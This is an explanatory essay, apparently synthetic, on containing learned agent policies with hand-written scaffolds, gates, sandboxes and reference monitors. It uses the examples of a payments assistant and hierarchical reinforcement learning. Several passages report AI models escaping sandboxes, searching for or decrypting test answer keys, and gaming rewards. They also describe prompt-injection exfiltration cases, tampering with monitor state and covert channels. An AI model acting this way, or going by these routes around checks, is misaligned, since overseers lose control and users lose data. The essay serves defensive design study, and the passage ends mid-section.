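# Hand-written program structure as a safety boundary around learned agent policies

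## What it would mean for a program to contain a learned policy

Many AI systems combine a trained component with hand-written code. The trained component might be a neural network that picks moves in a game, or a language model that writes the next message in a conversation. The hand-written code determines when the trained component runs, what data it receives and what happens to its output. Designers often rely on this code to keep the trained component within limits. Whether the code can do so depends on where it sits in the system, what it checks, and what the trained component can reach without going through it.

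### Policies, agents and scaffolds

The learned part of such a system implements a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next action from what the agent has observed. The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which Parr and Russell (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, define by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition model T and a reward function R. T gives the probability of each possible next state after an action, and R attaches a number to each such step. Their example is a maze of about 3,600 states with four actions: up, down, left and right. A move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise carries the agent off sideways. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 5. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

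r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and β, here 0.999, makes later rewards count slightly less. In reinforcement learning the agent usually starts without knowing T and improves its policy by trial and error. Nothing enters the sum except reward. If a harmful route raises the total, the best policy takes that route, unless the designer wrote the harm into the reward or removed the action.

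A language model loosely fits the same description, with the text so far as the observation and the next stretch of text as the action. To affect anything beyond the conversation, the model needs *tool calls*, which are structured requests for other code to run a named function. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application sends the model the conversation and a list of functions with the arguments they take. The model replies with a function name and arguments. Application code runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating the process until the model replies without a tool call.

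The code that runs this loop is the *scaffold*, or harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent" to mean the harness and the model working together. That usage makes sense for safety, since the same model can move money under one scaffold and only produce text under another.

Scaffolds differ in how much they leave to the model. *Building effective agents* (Schluntz and Zhang, Anthropic, December 2024) distinguishes *workflows*, in which written code fixes the path from one model call to the next, from *agents*, in which the model directs the process and chooses its tools. A workflow for writing a document might use one model call to draft an outline, code to check it, and another model call to write the text. An agent given the same job has tools and a loop, and can work in any order. Schluntz and Zhang recommend workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability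 matters, and agents for open-ended ones, where nobody can predict the number of steps. The two categories overlap, since an agent's loop is also written code, often with a cap on the number of rounds, and a workflow can hand one of its steps to an agent.

### Where the written structure sits

Take an assistant that sends email and moves money for its user, an example from Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?* The assistant has one function for sending a message to an address and another for transferring an amount to a recipient. It works under three rules:

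1. It never emails personal data to anyone outside an approved list.
2. Its transfers to any one recipient never exceed a fixed cap in a day.
3. After the user revokes its access, it sends nothing further.

Ray points out that a program can check the cap and the revocation exactly, but only a fallible judge can decide whether a message contains personal data, and this difference affects which rules a designer can enforce.

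Written structure can go in the *control flow*. The designer could turn the assistant into a bill-paying workflow in which code fetches an invoice, the model reads off the supplier and the amount, and code looks up the supplier's account and pays. The model never chooses between paying and emailing. But fixing the order of the steps doesn't fix the values that pass between them, so the model can still misread the amount, and a fraudster's invoice can still supply a false one.

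Code can also intercept the model's actions before they take effect. The model runs freely in its loop, and a *gate* receives each action it proposes. Ray's version checks the history of actions already carried out, then allows the new action, blocks it or substitutes another. To enforce the daily cap, the gate keeps a running total for each recipient and blocks any transfer that would push that total over the cap.

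The outermost place to put the boundary is around the whole process. The assistant runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment whose only network routes lead to the mail server and the bank. This boundary holds whatever the model proposes and whatever code it runs inside. But a filter on network destinations doesn't check what a message means, so it passes an email containing somebody's medical record just as it passes a harmless one.

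Control-flow structure has an older use that has little to do with harm. Parr and Russell wrote partial programs for their maze agent, leaving some steps as choice points for the learner to settle. Their simplest example is a machine that tells the agent to "repeatedly choose right or down", which rules out every policy that ever goes up or left. This constraint binds as firmly as any safety rule, but its purpose is to shorten the search. Parr and Russell prove that learning converges on the highest-reward policy among those the program permits. Andre and Russell (2000) give a similar reason for a richer language of this kind in *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, arguing that prior knowledge may make learning much faster.

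Someone who writes a program to speed up learning can safely leave a bad action available, because the learner will waste some training on it and then discover that it brings little reward. If a program meant to limit harm leaves the same action available, the limit fails the first time the learned part takes it, which is more likely if the action brings a high reward. Evidence that a structure helps an agent learn is therefore almost no evidence that it contains the agent. To judge containment, a designer has to examine the policies the program still allows and ask what the worst of them would do.

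### Four conditions for containment

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, gives the classic account of a check that an untrusted program cannot get around. It addresses the problem of letting people with different security clearances share one computer. A barrier around the machine does not protect against a user who is allowed to log in and can then run any program. The study's preferred remedy was the *reference monitor*, which compares every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a table of authorised references. The table's rows list users and programs, its columns list the things they might reach, and its entries give rights such as reading or writing.

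Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism that does the comparing. It must be tamper-proof, since altering the check destroys its value. It must always run, because if the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

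The Honeywell HIS 635 mainframe and its operating system, GCOS III, failed to meet all three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. Even if the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and several attempts to break in had already succeeded. Anderson also argued that failed break-in attempts leave a system's security unknown. The same caution applies when a developer reports that testers found no way out of a sandbox.

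In an AI system, the learned part takes the place of the untrusted user's program. Anderson's requirements carry over as *complete mediation* (every action with an effect passes through the check), *tamper resistance* (the learned part cannot change the check or the facts the check relies on) and *verifiability* (the check is small and definite enough for someone to establish that it works). A fourth condition is *coverage* (the rule, stated in terms the check can evaluate, excludes the harm its author had in mind). A written structure contains a learned part with respect to a particular harm when all four conditions hold.

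**Complete mediation.** *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a proxy between a language model and its tools, and argues that no tool call can avoid it. The argument depends on the operator making the proxy the only route to the tool server. According to Anthropic's documentation, however, web search and code execution can run in a separate loop on Anthropic's own servers, and the developer's application usually receives the results only afterwards. A gate in the application's loop cannot stop those calls. *Kairos* (2026) identifies a more general problem, which is that a monitor at the point where the scaffold dispatches tools checks only the actions that an agent declares. If the payments assistant also has a tool for running code, the gate can approve "run this program" without checking any effect the program then has on the network. *Kairos* therefore puts its monitor at a lower level,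 where data enters and leaves an isolated environment.

**Tamper resistance.** A check's code is easier to protect than the other things the check relies on. The check for the daily cap needs a clock, a running total and a way of telling recipients apart. If the assistant can write to the file that holds the total, it can get past the cap without changing the code. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a system for authorising tool calls, lets the agent propose calls but not change the rules, register values or issue approvals. According to the paper, its barrier works inside a single Python process and does not isolate arbitrary Python code. It therefore suits an agent that can only make tool calls, while an agent that can run programs beside it would need a stronger barrier.

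**Verifiability.** The core of Agenra has machine-checked proofs in Lean. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues list what they take on trust around that core, including the code that translates the rules, the code that passes calls along, the Lean compiler and the behaviour of the tools. This list is more useful than a bare claim of verification because it shows operators where to look. Checks that use a second language model are harder to verify. Schroeder de Witt (2026) observes in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that learned agents generally have no complete specification of their behaviour, which makes exhaustive certification difficult. When a model judges whether an email contains personal data, the check includes a part that nobody can verify in Anderson's sense.

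Anderson could take the rules as given because the military already had a system of clearances, but the designer of an assistant has to write them. In the report-sending task that Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues use, an agent may send the public fields of a private report to one person, Alice, at most once. An early version of the rules allowed only public material and only Alice's address, but this also permitted unrelated public text. Requiring the message to come from the tool that strips out private fields was still too weak, since an attacker's document could go through the same tool and use up the single permitted send. A further rule about the tool's input stopped that. The monitor applied each version correctly, but its designers note that a monitor cannot enforce a missing rule.

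Coverage has also failed in a shipped product. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes a vulnerability that outside researchers disclosed in Claude Cowork, a desktop assistant that runs code in a virtual machine. The machine's *egress control*, which limits outgoing traffic, allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers because the product needs them. Those servers also accept file uploads from any customer. Hidden instructions in a document led the model to send a user's files to an attacker's account there. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic writes. The company now says that putting a destination on an *allowlist*, a list of permitted destinations, grants access to every function available there. It fixed the vulnerability by accepting only requests that carry the virtual machine's own credentials, which in effect redefined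 the rule in terms closer to the harm it was meant to prevent.

### The channel that has to stay open

Keeping data secret is difficult even with better checking. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data and wants to be certain that it passes nothing to its owner. Blocking the service from reading other files is fairly easy, but stopping it from passing on the data it was given is much harder. It could leave a file where the owner will find it, send the owner a message, or vary its use of the machine so that another program can detect the changes in speed. Lampson calls a path like the last one, which was not intended for communication at all, a *covert channel*.

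Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would solve the problem, but Lampson calls it impractical because even ordinary reading, writing and sharing of the processor involve the operating system and can leave traces that others observe. The service can also encode data in the amount of the bill, which its owner has to receive. Restricting the bill to 1,024 possible values limits this leak to log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Eliminating it requires what Lampson calls *masking*, in which the customer determines the bill and the service only accepts or rejects the job.

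Masking works only partly for the payments assistant. Written code can compute the amount of a transfer from a trusted invoice record, so that the model cannot influence it, but the code cannot write the body of an email, because that is what the user wanted the model to do. When an output is useful because the model chose it, that choice can carry information. Lampson's service could return its main result to the customer alone, whereas the assistant's emails and payments are meant to go to third parties.

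Lampson's less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage but limit its rate. Schroeder de Witt argues that this gives less protection when the sender is a capable learned agent. Limiting the number of bits limits harm only under a further assumption, such as that the sender will not use them to reveal the most damaging fact available. An ordinary program isn't designed to favor one fragment of a record over another, but a strategic agent might use a single bit to reveal whether a person has a certain diagnosis. The argument is conceptual, without experimental evidence, and it requires a receiver who shares enough background with the sender to interpret the signal. The risk seems greatest where several agents work together, and lower for a single assistant with no receiver.

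Confinement is also narrower than containment. Lampson notes that a service can injure the customer by doing the job badly, but sets this problem aside as having no general technical solution short of certifying the program. A wrong answer at least leaves the customer with evidence. If an assistant can move money, though, doing the job badly includes paying the wrong person, and evidence may not bring the money back.

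### Two sources of pressure on the boundary

An outsider can misdirect the learned part into acting outside its limits. With a language model, this usually happens through *prompt injection*, in which the model treats text it reads as data as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, he argues that the weakness may never go away entirely, because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, without the separation between commands and data that a database can enforce. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the older security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into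 acting for it. He advises assuming that an attacker may gain the use of any tool the model has, and constraining the system's actions with ordinary deterministic code.

The other kind of failure does not require an outsider. The learned part may pursue the goal it was given by means its designers did not intend. Anthropic reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's history for answers to a coding test, and recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. This ability is sometimes welcome. In a simulated airline-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 failed the test as written because it found a loophole in the booking policy, but Anthropic judged the result better for the customer.

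The two threats test a boundary in different ways. An outsider wants something specific, such as a file or a payment, and can try again with new wording. Anthropic reported in 2026 that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. A model working on its task has no fixed target, but it may try another path when an action is blocked and so find a gap in mediation during ordinary work.

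In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, instructions that included sending credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the legitimate user, so a defence based on the user's intent had nothing to detect. Human approval is a weak substitute because users of Claude Code accepted roughly 93% of the permission requests they saw. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked, because they block the transfer whatever the reason for it.

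Written structure is attractive mainly because it works regardless of motive. Anderson assumed a malicious user when designing his monitor, so it did not need to identify which users were malicious. But this helps only when the rule covers the harm. Suppose the user tells the payments assistant to settle a bill that exceeds the daily cap per recipient, and the supplier has two bank accounts. If the gate counts each account as a separate recipient, the assistant can pay half into each without breaking a rule, even though there is no attacker and every check works. The boundary has failed if the cap was meant to limit the loss from any single fraudulent supplier, but it may have done its job if the cap was meant only to limit the damage from a mistyped account number.

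## Partial programs: fixed control flow with learned choices

The bill-paying workflow is a *partial program*, in which code fixes the order of the steps and a model decides what happens at the *choice points*. Reinforcement learning researchers developed the theory of partial programs around 2000, for agents that choose from short lists of moves. A language model often returns free text at a choice point, and when it does, the same fixed steps limit what the agent can do much less.

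### Hierarchical abstract machines

Parr and Russell call their partial programs *hierarchical abstract machines*, or HAMs. A HAM is a collection of small machines that can call one another as subroutines. Each machine moves between states of four types:

- An *action* state carries out an action in the environment, such as a move to the right.
- A *call* state starts another machine.
- A *choice* state has several possible next states, and the learner picks one.
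- A *stop* state ends the machine and returns control to its caller.

After an action or a call, the next state can depend on what the agent then observes.

The HAM for their maze has three levels. The top level does little more than choose among the four directions, at the start and again at every intersection or corner. The second level has one machine per direction, which moves the agent along a hallway. When the agent meets an obstacle, this machine reaches a choice state with four strategies, two that back away from the obstacle and two that follow its walls. The third level turns each strategy into single moves. Wall-following fails at concave obstacles, while backing away works everywhere but can waste time, so the learner has to discover where to use each.

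To find the best choices, Parr and Russell combine the HAM, H, with the maze, M, into a single process written H∘M. Each of its states pairs a position in the program with a position in the maze. In an action state, both positions can change and the agent collects the usual reward. In a choice state, only the program position changes and the reward is zero. H∘M is a Markov decision process, so standard methods can solve it. Most of its states involve no decision, because the program permits only one next step. Removing them leaves a process with only the choice points, where one decision can lead to many moves. Parr and Russell prove that the best policy for this reduced process corresponds to the best maze policy the HAM permits. This property is usually called *hierarchical optimality*.

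A learner that doesn't know the maze's transition probabilities can reach the same policy by trial and error. Ordinary *Q-learning* keeps a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Parr and Russell's variant, HAMQ-learning, keeps estimates only for choice points. Between choice points it tracks an accumulated reward G, which starts at 0, and an accumulated discount D, which starts at 1. After each move with reward r, it updates both:

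G ← G + D·r, then D ← β·D

At the next choice point, it corrects its estimate for the choice a that it made at the previous one:

Q([s, m], a) ← Q([s, m], a) + α (G + D·V([t, n]) − Q([s, m], a))

Here s and m are the maze state and machine state at the previous choice point, t and n are those at the new one, V is the highest estimate available at the new one, and α sets the size of the correction. After the update, G and D are reset to 0 and 1. Suppose a choice leads to the goal in three moves, with rewards of 0, 0 and 5. G is then 0.999² × 5 ≈ 4.99, and a single update credits the reward from all three moves to the choice that began them. Ordinary Q-learning passes that information back one move at a time. Parr and Russell's proof that HAMQ-learning converges on the best permitted policy assumes a finite environment and suitable conditions on exploration and on how α shrinks.

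When the transition probabilities were known, solving the reduced process for the maze took 185 seconds, compared with 4,544 for the original. Building the reduced process took another 866 seconds, so the total was still under a quarter of the original time. Without the probabilities, HAMQ-learning needed 270,000 iterations to reach a level that Q-learning reached after 9,000,000. Q-learning had not matched HAMQ-learning's eventual performance even after 20,000,000 iterations.

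### Commands and outcomes

A HAM guarantees that the agent issues only commands the program allows at that point. This holds from the first step of training, even if the learner never improves. The guarantee requires only complete mediation and tamper resistance, while hierarchical optimality requires more, including an agent that observes the complete state of its environment.

But a command in this maze is not the same as a move, since one in five sends the agent sideways. Take Parr and Russell's "right or down" machine. If slips split evenly between the two sides, a command to go right sends the agent up with probability 0.1, and a command to go down sends it left with probability 0.1. Whatever the learner chooses, then, each step away from the walls has a 0.1 chance of going in a direction that the program never commands. Over ten such steps the chance of at least one is

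1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

So a program that rules out every command to go up or left still leaves the agent with about a 65% chance of going up or left within ten steps. If there were a pit directly above a hallway, the agent could still slip into it. An author who knew how slips work could reduce this risk by allowing only "down" beside the pit, since those slips go sideways. That rule depends on a model of the environment, which the author of a HAM doesn't otherwise need. Designers address this problem with *shields*, which are checks they compute from such a model.

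The program's own branches also depend on observation. The hallway machines use a long-range sonar to detect intersections. If the sonar missed one, the agent would continue down the hallway while still following its program exactly.

### The delivery robot

In *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Andre and Russell add features of ordinary programming languages to HAMs. Routines can take parameters, so one routine for walking in a given direction replaces four. Routines can also store values in memory. A program can include an *interrupt*, which suspends a routine to handle a condition and then resumes it, or an *abort*, which ends the routine early.

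The test environment is a simulated building with 38,400 states. A robot delivers mail and patrols four locations, A to D, where extra rewards sometimes appear. It also has to recharge its battery, clean its camera lens and avoid the furniture. The program for this robot needs 9 machines, compared with 63 in the original language. It leaves 7,816 choice points and cuts the number of values to learn from 307,200 to 15,800.

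Interrupts also matter for containment, and they are the closest the language comes to complete mediation. The original language lacked them, so the author would have to add an instruction to clean a dirty lens after every state of every machine, and one omission would leave a gap. With an interrupt, the author writes the instruction once at the top level and it applies to everything below.

Andre and Russell wrote the patrol routine on the assumption that the robot should move among A, B, C and D until there was mail to deliver. To travel, the robot called a routine named Nav with a destination and a speed, and Nav left the route for the robot to learn. But the penalty for late mail was high enough that the best behaviour was to wait in the mail room for the next item. The program had no routine for waiting, so the robot learned to call Nav and then stay in the mail room instead of going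 to the destination. It could still deliver new mail because the program interrupted the patrol whenever mail arrived.

Andre and Russell then constrained the program further to prevent loitering. This time the robot learned a policy in which Nav meant travelling to the destination. The policy earned less reward than waiting would have, though they do not report how much less. They see this as a natural debugging cycle, in which the designer examines what the agent has learned and adjusts the program.

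The robot had followed its program throughout. The authors named the routine "Nav" for what they expected it to do, but its fixed steps evidently allowed the robot to stay where it was. Every command went through the program, so mediation was complete, but coverage failed if the authors wanted a patrol. They could reasonably have preferred the waiting robot, since it delivered the mail faster. A building manager who relied on the patrol to spot intruders would have judged it differently.

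Hierarchical optimality makes such results more likely. If the highest-reward policy that a program permits involves misusing a routine, a learner that converges as the theorem describes will misuse it. A weaker learner might have kept patrolling because it never discovered the alternative. The debugging cycle works well in simulation, where an unexpected policy does no damage, but only if someone checks what the routine does as well as the total reward.

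Language models trained by reinforcement learning have shown a similar mismatch. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, a system for solving mathematics problems in which a "meta-thinking" agent that plans and monitors alternates with a "reasoning" agent that calculates. Training rewards only the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often copied or summarised the planner's message, or returned a blank, and the planner did almost all the work. Accuracy on one benchmark fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after, and an instruction to avoid trivial responses raised it only to 75.6%.

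Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to a term in the training objective that divides by the number of turns, which favours short exchanges. Removing the term reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. The system still called the reasoning agent in its turn, as the fixed structure required, but the structure did not ensure that the agent did any reasoning.

### Subgoals, options and ALisp

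Andre and Russell contrast their approach with one that gives each routine a subgoal. Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* describes MAXQ, a method of this kind. The programmer defines each subtask by a test for when it is over and a local reward for ending it in a good state, and the agent learns how to reach that state. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) developed *options*, which leave the agent less to learn. In their simple form, the programmer supplies a complete policy for each subtask, and the agent learns only which one to run next.

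A subgoal could have discouraged the robot from loitering inside Nav, but subgoals can cause other problems. Dietterich describes a robot that must leave a room by one of two doors to reach a goal in the next room. If the subtask is simply to leave, the robot learns to use the nearest door even when the other door gives a shorter route to the goal. MAXQ therefore guarantees only *recursive optimality*, meaning that each subtask's policy is the best one given the policies of the subtasks below it. Dietterich also found it easy to define subtasks badly. If the subtask for the second room counts as complete when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room, the robot will return to the first room from most positions, because a door is closer than the goal. The program then sends it back and forth forever.

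With both methods, a designer can also lose a boundary while improving performance. According to Dietterich, adding every basic action to the list of options allows the learner to reach the best policy overall. But the list then no longer excludes any action. With MAXQ, a designer can use the learned values to run an improved policy that no longer respects the division into subtasks, which removes any limit the hierarchy imposed.

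In *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Andre and Russell (2002) describe ALisp as essentially Lisp with added constructs for choice points, where the program leaves a choice unspecified. They show that a learner can learn faster by ignoring irrelevant parts of the state, while keeping hierarchical optimality. The public code library, *programmable-reinforcement-learning*, describes the learner's task as finding the best "completion" of a partial program.

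### Language-model workflows

A closely related design has returned in programs that call language models. *EnCompass* (Li, Solar-Lezama and colleagues, 2025) lets programmers put a `branchpoint()` statement wherever a model's output may vary in quality. It represents the state of the program as a marked location and the values of the program's variables, much as Parr and Russell paired a position in the program with a position in the maze. EnCompass then runs the program along many branches and returns the result from the highest-scoring branch.

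A HAM's learner can try every option at a choice point, but EnCompass has to sample because no one can list every text a model might return. Its search also favours any branch that scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring function, just as the robot's learning favoured waiting. EnCompass can copy a program's variables before trying another branch, but it cannot copy the outside world, so if two branches each pay the same invoice, the supplier gets paid twice.

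The payments assistant could use the following partial program, which handles one invoice at a time:

```
invoice  = next_invoice()
supplier = choose(approved_suppliers, invoice)  # model picks from a list
amount   = read_number(invoice)                 # model returns a number
step     = choose([PAY, QUERY], invoice)        # model picks from a list

paid = False
if revoked(): stop
if step == PAY and 0 < amount <= cap_left(supplier):
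    pay(account_on_file(supplier), amount)
    paid = True

message  = write_email(invoice, paid)           # model returns free text
if revoked(): stop
send(address_on_file(supplier), message)
```

The fixed lines limit what the assistant can do. Each pass through the program makes at most one payment and sends at most one email, and money goes only to accounts on file for approved suppliers. The daily cap holds whatever number the model returns, provided that `cap_left` keeps a correct total. That total is per supplier, so splitting a bill between two bank accounts does not avoid the cap. The program checks that the amount is above zero because the model can return a negative number. After the user revokes access, the assistant sends nothing further, apart from an action already under way when the revocation arrives.

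The fixed steps do not ensure that the model picks the right supplier or queries a bill when it should. Below the cap, a misread amount, a fraudulent invoice or a genuine invoice that arrives twice can still get through. The model can also write anything in the email. It can tell the supplier that an unpaid bill has been paid. Even when every fixed step works, the email can break the first of the assistant's three rules by including personal data from the invoice when the supplier is not on the list approved to receive it.

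Lampson's method of counting bits roughly measures how much each choice point leaves open. A choice among 64 suppliers can carry at most 6 bits of information, and a choice between paying and querying at most 1. An amount in cents up to $1,000 has 100,000 possible values, or about 17 bits, while an email of a few hundred words can carry thousands of bits.

The program can indirectly limit what the email contains by limiting the model's input. If each call starts afresh, `write_email` receives only one invoice and a yes or no, so it cannot reveal the user's other correspondence. An agent that works in a loop with its entire history in context could include anything from that history in the email.

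Parr and Russell's convergence theorem does not apply to a language model trained elsewhere and called from a workflow, so nothing guarantees that the model's choices are the best available. The guarantee about commands still holds, because it comes from the code and does not require the model to have learned anything from the program.

### What a choice point can return

A choice from a fixed list is the easiest kind to analyse. *Agent-Native by Design* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) presents Jac, an extension of Python whose `visit ... by llm()` statement works like a HAM's choice state. The program supplies the possible next steps and the model selects among them. The paper's example is a coding agent that plans, explores files, makes edits and runs tests in a fixed order. After the tests, the model chooses between editing again and finishing. Each phase has its own permitted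 tools, and the program stops after a set number of phases.

When the same agent is written with the LangGraph framework, the options after testing appear in three places, and a programmer who changes them in one place has to change them in the other two. In Jac, a single declaration both makes a step executable and offers it to the model, so the steps offered always match the steps the program can execute. This helps anyone reviewing the program as a limit on the agent, because the options are all in one place.

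However, the list covers only the moves between phases, and the step limit counts phases, not the tool calls made within them. The testing phase also runs code that the model has just edited, so it can execute almost anything the model wrote, even though its place in the order is fixed. The safety of this depends on how the tests are isolated.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* for keeping every loop and branch in code. Given eight web pages to summarise, a model that controls the loop may fetch one page twice and skip another, whereas a three-line loop in code visits each exactly once. In their design the model "cannot alter the program's execution path", but at each step it can use any tool the task calls for. If one step gives it both a mail tool and a shell, it can do most of what the fixed order was supposed to prevent within that step. The model can also write new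 functions, which become part of the fixed structure once they pass the caller's tests.

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a definition that helps separate these cases. Let x be the state of the system when it calls the model, c the model's reply, and h(x, c) the state that follows. Roughly, control flow is fixed at x if some states cannot come next whatever the model replies. At the opposite extreme, the harness runs the reply as a program. O'Connor proves that the model can then select any next state, up to a technical equivalence, and can reproduce any computable scheme of control. The approach is also practical, since six existing models each solved at least 12 of 32 tasks from a coding benchmark this way without special training.

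To assess how well a workflow limits an agent, a designer can ask which states h(x, c) can reach across all possible replies c. If the reply only chooses between paying and querying, there are two. If a step passes the reply to an interpreter, the workflow can reach any state the interpreter allows, and the fixed steps before and after make little difference. O'Connor's system sets some limits there by letting users choose which groups of potentially dangerous functions to make available.

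A choice point can return a whole program and still have narrow effects. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes an approach in which the model writes code in Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows what effects it can have on the outside world. The system checks the type before running the code and returns any type error to the model for another attempt. Where the scaffold expects an integer, the generated code can calculate one but cannot read a file or open a network connection.

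Zhou and colleagues' main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. They define a type that permits only searching DBLP, fetching an entry and adding a fetched entry to a file. A second type marks entries as coming from DBLP, and only the library can create values of that type, so the model cannot make up an entry. If the agent's code calls another agent, the second agent has the same restrictions, or tighter ones.

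Any property the language enforces for all well-typed programs provably holds for the whole system. This requires the scaffold to be written in the same language as the generated code, and the generated code to stay within a subset of Haskell that excludes its unsafe features. The guarantee also covers only what the type expresses. The agent cannot invent a bibliography entry, but it can fill the bibliography with irrelevant papers. In the payments assistant, a type could make it impossible to pay an account that is not on file, but it would not restrict what the agent writes in the body of an email.

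### Performance under a fixed order

Designers often fix control flow for reasons other than safety, and the evidence on performance is mixed. In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, Lwin and Kumar (2026) compared having code determine the order of the steps with having the model do so, using the same models, prompts and tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the translated programs gave the right output on 96.6% of tests under fixed order and 96.4% under model control. Fixed order also did slightly better in the worst runs and used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. But with all three models tested, model control more often produced a translation that passed every test, by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points.

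Qi and colleagues report a much larger advantage for fixed control on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer-use tasks. Their agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded on 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps, while the same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. This comparison is less controlled than Lwin and Kumar's, since the two agents may differ in more than whether the program or the model runs the loop. Qi and colleagues accept that open-ended work with no known structure may go better when the model controls the loop.

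Neither result measures containment. In Lwin and Kumar's experiment, both arrangements included a tool for running shell commands, but the fixed one removed the model's control over when to use it. That restriction could matter a great deal if the model were misdirected, but a test of translation quality would not detect its effect on containment.

*Compiled AI* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which a model writes the workflow once, before deployment, and no model decides the order of steps after that. Any later model calls go through tools with fixed input and output formats. This removes the choice points from the control flow, but because a model wrote it, the arrangement relies on checks where a HAM relies on its human author's judgment. The generated code must pass these checks, which cover security, syntax, execution and accuracy, before anyone uses it.

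## Which rules a check before each action can enforce

A fixed order of steps does little to limit an agent within a step that offers many tools. A gate limits the actions themselves by checking each one before it runs. It can enforce some rules exactly, such as a daily spending cap, but it cannot guarantee others, such as a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. Computer security researchers worked out most of the reasons for this difference before language models could use tools, and Ray has adapted their results to agents whose actions are hard to undo.

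### Bad prefixes and safety properties

An agent's run is a sequence of actions, and a rule divides all possible sequences into permitted and forbidden ones. Suppose the payments assistant may transfer at most 100 per day to each recipient. If it transfers 70 to Alice, emails Bob, and then transfers another 40 to Alice on the same day, the third action breaks the rule. These three actions form a *bad prefix*, a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a permitted sequence.

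A rule is a *safety property* if every sequence of actions it forbids has a bad prefix, meaning a finite series of opening actions that no permitted sequence begins with. "Safety" is a technical term here, so a ban on sending email on Tuesdays is a safety property, while some much more important rules are not.

The rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment is a *liveness property*, not a safety property. A rule is a liveness property if every finite sequence of actions can be continued in a way that satisfies it. Even if the assistant takes a thousand other actions after a payment, the confirmation could still come next, so the violation never becomes definite.

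### Monitors that can only stop a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and end the program when its next step would break a rule. Reference monitors and firewalls are examples. The paper proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

The proof starts from the fact that a monitor observes only a single run, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. The program might end at any moment, so the monitor cannot allow a forbidden beginning even if later steps could make the whole run acceptable. Any rejection must also come after a finite number of steps. A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

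Rules about information flow fail the first condition. Suppose the assistant emails a supplier the word "yes". This reveals something about a confidential record only if the assistant would have written "no" had the record been different, and the run itself doesn't show that. A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file, which the monitor can enforce with only two states, one before the first read and one after. But the ban also blocks harmless messages, and the strictest possible rule would block every action.

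These monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. One example is a rule that no user waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a shared resource. This is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing. If the limit counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program. A monitor would also be unable to enforce a rule that the payments assistant must report any suspicious invoice within an hour, because halting the assistant before the deadline doesn't produce a report.

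Schneider assumes that every relevant step reaches the monitor (complete mediation) and that the program cannot write to the monitor's state (tamper resistance). He also notes that the ban on sending after reading works only if its author has identified every way of sending a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". The assistant's revocation rule has the same weakness. If a bank transfer can carry a note to the recipient, a gate that checks only the email function leaves a way to send messages after the user has revoked access.

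### Holding actions back

*Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) gives monitors more options. An *edit automaton* can suppress an action the program attempts and insert actions of its own. It can therefore hold an action back while reporting to the program that it succeeded, then carry it out later if the sequence of actions turns out to be acceptable. Databases do something similar when they save a group of changes only once the whole group is complete.

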